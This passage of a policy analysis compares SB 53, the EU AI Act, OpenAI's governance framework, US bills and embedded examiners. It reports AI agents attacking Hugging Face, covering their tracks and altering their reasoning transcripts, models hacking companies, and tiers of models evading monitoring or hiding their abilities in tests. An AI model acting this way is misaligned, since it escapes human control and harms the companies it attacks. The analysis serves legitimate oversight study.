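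| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk |
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer, in advance and in measurable terms if it follows the Code |
| Who enforces | The Attorney General, in court | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
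| Power to take a model off the market | No | Yes |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine is €600 million. The last row matters at least as much. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. A developer could treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but losing the European market would be much harder to accept.

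### How OpenAI answers both laws with one document

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is both the company's SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework for the EU Code. It uses California's definition of severe harm, which starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, so it covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI lists four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It has three tiers for each except manipulation, which it thinks it can address better by monitoring a model after release. The tiers for loss of control are the most relevant to unmonitored action:

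| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks, but below the level of an expert | Deceives people only in narrow tests that prompt it to |
| 2 | Roughly match an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Beat the best experts at most complex projects and work alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

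The right-hand column roughly indicates the miss rate. For a Tier 3 model, the catch rate could be close to zero whenever the model was hiding something, so reviewing every action would achieve very little. It would also be hard to establish that a model had reached Tier 3, because it could conceal its abilities in the tests. OpenAI partly allows for this by sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI can't rule that out.

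The framework is much less definite about what happens once a model reaches a tier. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it doesn't define those levels or attach a particular safeguard to each tier. Tests with pass marks fixed in advance inform the decision, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment". OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially. The public version doesn't give enough detail to predict which result would stop a release, though OpenAI may have given the Commission more in the full version.

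More usefully, OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. These resemble the list of changes that would void a safety case. If OpenAI published the conditions, outsiders could watch for them.

### The first disputes in California

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first accusation under SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI broke the law at least three times, with the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and Astra in September. OpenAI published no risk tiers for any of them.

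OpenAI is "confident" that it complied. It points out that it assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and that the newer document explains how those practices meet legal requirements.

That is a reasonable answer for cyber offence. OpenAI's Tier 3 has almost the same wording as its Critical threshold, so rating Astra Critical effectively placed it in Tier 3. The answer is weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess as a separate category. OpenAI states in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control. If it did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary when it released the model. If it didn't, it seems to have departed from its own framework. OpenAI could reply that it promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", or that the alignment tests it published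 count as a summary. A court would have to decide, and the state isn't publicly known to have brought a case over this.

If it did, and won on all three releases, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million, assuming each release counted as one violation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies are free to choose their rules but then have to follow them. This gives companies a reason to choose vague rules. A developer that had promised only to "consider" loss of control would be in a safer legal position than OpenAI is.

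The state's main action concerns the attack on Hugging Face. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and refused to give details of all the incidents.

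OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. Similar incidents at other developers are relevant to whether the state is treating OpenAI fairly, but they don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

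The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so SB 53 may still be relevant. The older laws give the state an advantage because a court can use them to order OpenAI to stop dangerous testing, whereas SB 53's only penalty for breaking a framework is a fine. If Bonta wins, a judge could require OpenAI to meet conditions before it tests a model. That would give California a threshold that the developer didn't choose, though it would apply only to OpenAI.

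California already had some influence over OpenAI. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the state's Attorney General announced that negotiations over the company's restructuring had secured concessions, including a commitment to prioritise safety. As with Utah's prescribing agreements, the state could ask for terms because the company wanted something from it.

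### Enforcement in Europe

Developers have had to meet the EU's obligations for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists the powers the Commission gained on that date. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a developer to make changes or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Members of the public, companies that build on someone else's model, and whistleblowers each have a channel for complaints.

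The AI Office moved fairly quickly. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August. These requests use the mildest of its powers. By early December there was no publicly known fine or order to withdraw a model under the rules for general-purpose models, which isn't surprising after four months.

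The Office's capacity is a bigger concern. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), who have to cover every developer with a powerful model on the European market. The Office also depends on learning about problems in time. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU found out about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, and urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

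### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that President Trump has laid out a safety framework under which companies regulate themselves. Members of Congress have made three stronger proposals, which the AI policy newsletter Transformer compared on 4 December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could stop a model.

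| Proposal | When the regulator could stop a model | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | If it finds the model dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | By withholding approval, which an advanced model would need before release | |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | If it finds the model dangerous | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

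The main difference is what happens when the evidence is unclear or the regulator's staff are too busy to look. A regulator that has to find a model dangerous before stopping it will let it through, while one that has to approve each model will hold it back. Under Anthropic's original policy, doubt also counted against the model, but the company itself judged how much doubt there was.

Requiring approval could also delay a harmless model for months simply because an office the size of the EU's had a backlog. As long as the requirement covers only the few most capable models, risking a delay is usually better than risking severe harm from a frontier model, which may be impossible to reverse.

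All three proposals would need a workable definition of "dangerous". Without binding standards, the FRONTIER Act might leave the regulator and the developer to argue about each model separately. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. Effective compute would grow 27-fold in that time at the ninefold annual rate used in Anthropic's policy example. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would still apply wherever it is stricter.

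### Examiners inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have meanwhile begun to give private examiners access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In November OpenAI agreed terms with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

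| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Roughly what an employee can | What falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
| What they may publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic can't veto | Their own findings |
| What the company may hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also ask for a delay |
| Power to stop a model | None announced | None announced |

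METR's arrangement is stronger because an examiner with general access can investigate anything unexpected. Someone hired to test a particular safeguard may never see the part of the company where the problems are. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

The right to redact may matter more than it sounds. After Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, readers still learned METR's opinion, which is useful, but they couldn't check it. The OpenAI agreements seem to have produced no published findings yet. It would be worrying if assessors such as Transluce, which found signs of a possible further incident at OpenAI in September, became more reluctant to publish such findings once they had access and feared losing it.

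The comparison with banks also overstates METR's power. METR can only tell the public what it found, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners, who report to a regulator that can restrict the bank's business.

### The gap around internal deployment

Regulators and outside examiners know least about models that developers use only internally, and several of this year's worst incidents began with such models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from GovAI researcher Alan Chan that these models often run without safeguards or much safety testing. OpenAI has acknowledged intentionally leaving safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring used on its public versions when they hacked three companies.

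Chan adds that the evaluations companies publish may not represent how they use their models. A developer might test a model with its classifiers on, publish a low miss rate, and then run the model internally with the classifiers off. The published rate would be accurate for the test but would not apply to the riskier internal use.

SB 53 partly covers internal use. A developer's framework must explain how the developer manages the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company, but public reports are due only when a model goes to outside users. An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal models public, but now the state receives confidential summaries. Because these are due every three months, a developer could use a new model for most of a quarter before officials read anything about it, far longer than the Hugging Face attack, which lasted less than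 three days.

The rule on incidents is also narrow. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model to get past its developer's controls also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. No injuries are known from the Hugging Face attack, so the deception rule is probably the one that would apply. Chan's colleague Sam Manning told reporters that the agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their reasoning, which might be enough to count as an incident. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model reached a system outside the company without permission.

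European law may have a similar gap. Its obligations apply to developers with advanced models on the EU market, and it isn't clear how far they cover a model that a company uses only in its American offices. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has released, but assesses the risks of internal use only "in some cases".

Embedded examiners could help, because they can see models months before customers do. But they may still struggle to work out what happened. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used on the agents' records "super, super unreliable". An examiner with full access to millions of logged actions also has limited attention, like any other reviewer.

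### Outdated numbers and examiners who need permission

One objection to legal thresholds is that they go out of date. SB 53 identifies frontier models by training compute, but better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, then in about two years a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ today. SB 53 would then not cover some models as capable as those it was written for.

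California has tried to allow for this by requiring its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend changes, though the legislature would still have to adopt them. Another option is to let developers set the capability thresholds and revise them as models change, but developers could then also relax them. Limits on harm would stay useful for longer than either. Aviation still uses a failure rate from the Concorde era because it describes an acceptable number of accidents rather than a particular kind of aircraft. SB 53 already mentions 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't set the highest acceptable probability of such an incident.

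Embedded examiners depend on the companies' consent. A developer can narrow the examiners' scope or decline to renew an agreement, and is most likely to do so when the examiners have found something serious. Examiners also come from a small pool of experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that receives SB 53 reports. Such moves spread knowledge, but an examiner who may later want a job at the company has a reason to be lenient.

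Voluntary access is more secure than it looks, because a company that expelled a well-known examiner would attract attention. It was also available this autumn, while the SAFE AI Act's evaluators are at least 18 months away. But attention is a weak deterrent for a company that believes it is about to fall behind, and compulsory access would be better. The Commission can already require access to models, although it has few staff to use that power.

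Developers could also use existing law to make their examiners harder to remove. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to comply with what it wrote. If Anthropic added METR's current access to its framework, then to withdraw that access it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days, or risk a lawsuit from the Attorney General.
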